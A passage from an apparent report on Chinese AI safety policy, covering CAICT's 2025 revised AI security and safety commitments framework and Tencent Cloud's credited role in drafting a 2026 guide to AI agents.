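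In July 2025, CAICT led the launch of a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) from CnAISDA, a Chinese network for research on AI development and safety. The revision adds promises to prevent misuse in high-risk areas and to cooperate internationally. The announcement names no signatories, so it doesn't show whether Tencent, which signed the first version, accepted this one. CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing, which could provide the evidence that the first version didn't require.

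Tencent's largest known contribution to CAICT's work is to the 2026 guide to agents, which lists Tencent Cloud second among its main writers, after CAICT. This suggests that Tencent Cloud helped draft the guide, although AIIA doesn't say in the preface who wrote which part. The credit is to Tencent's cloud business, not Zhuque Lab, so it doesn't show that the lab's four layers influenced the guide. Tencent Cloud may have had a commercial reason to take part. According to the preface, China's cloud companies were widely offering one-click installation and hosting for these agents. Customers are more likely to pay for an agent they think they can run safely.
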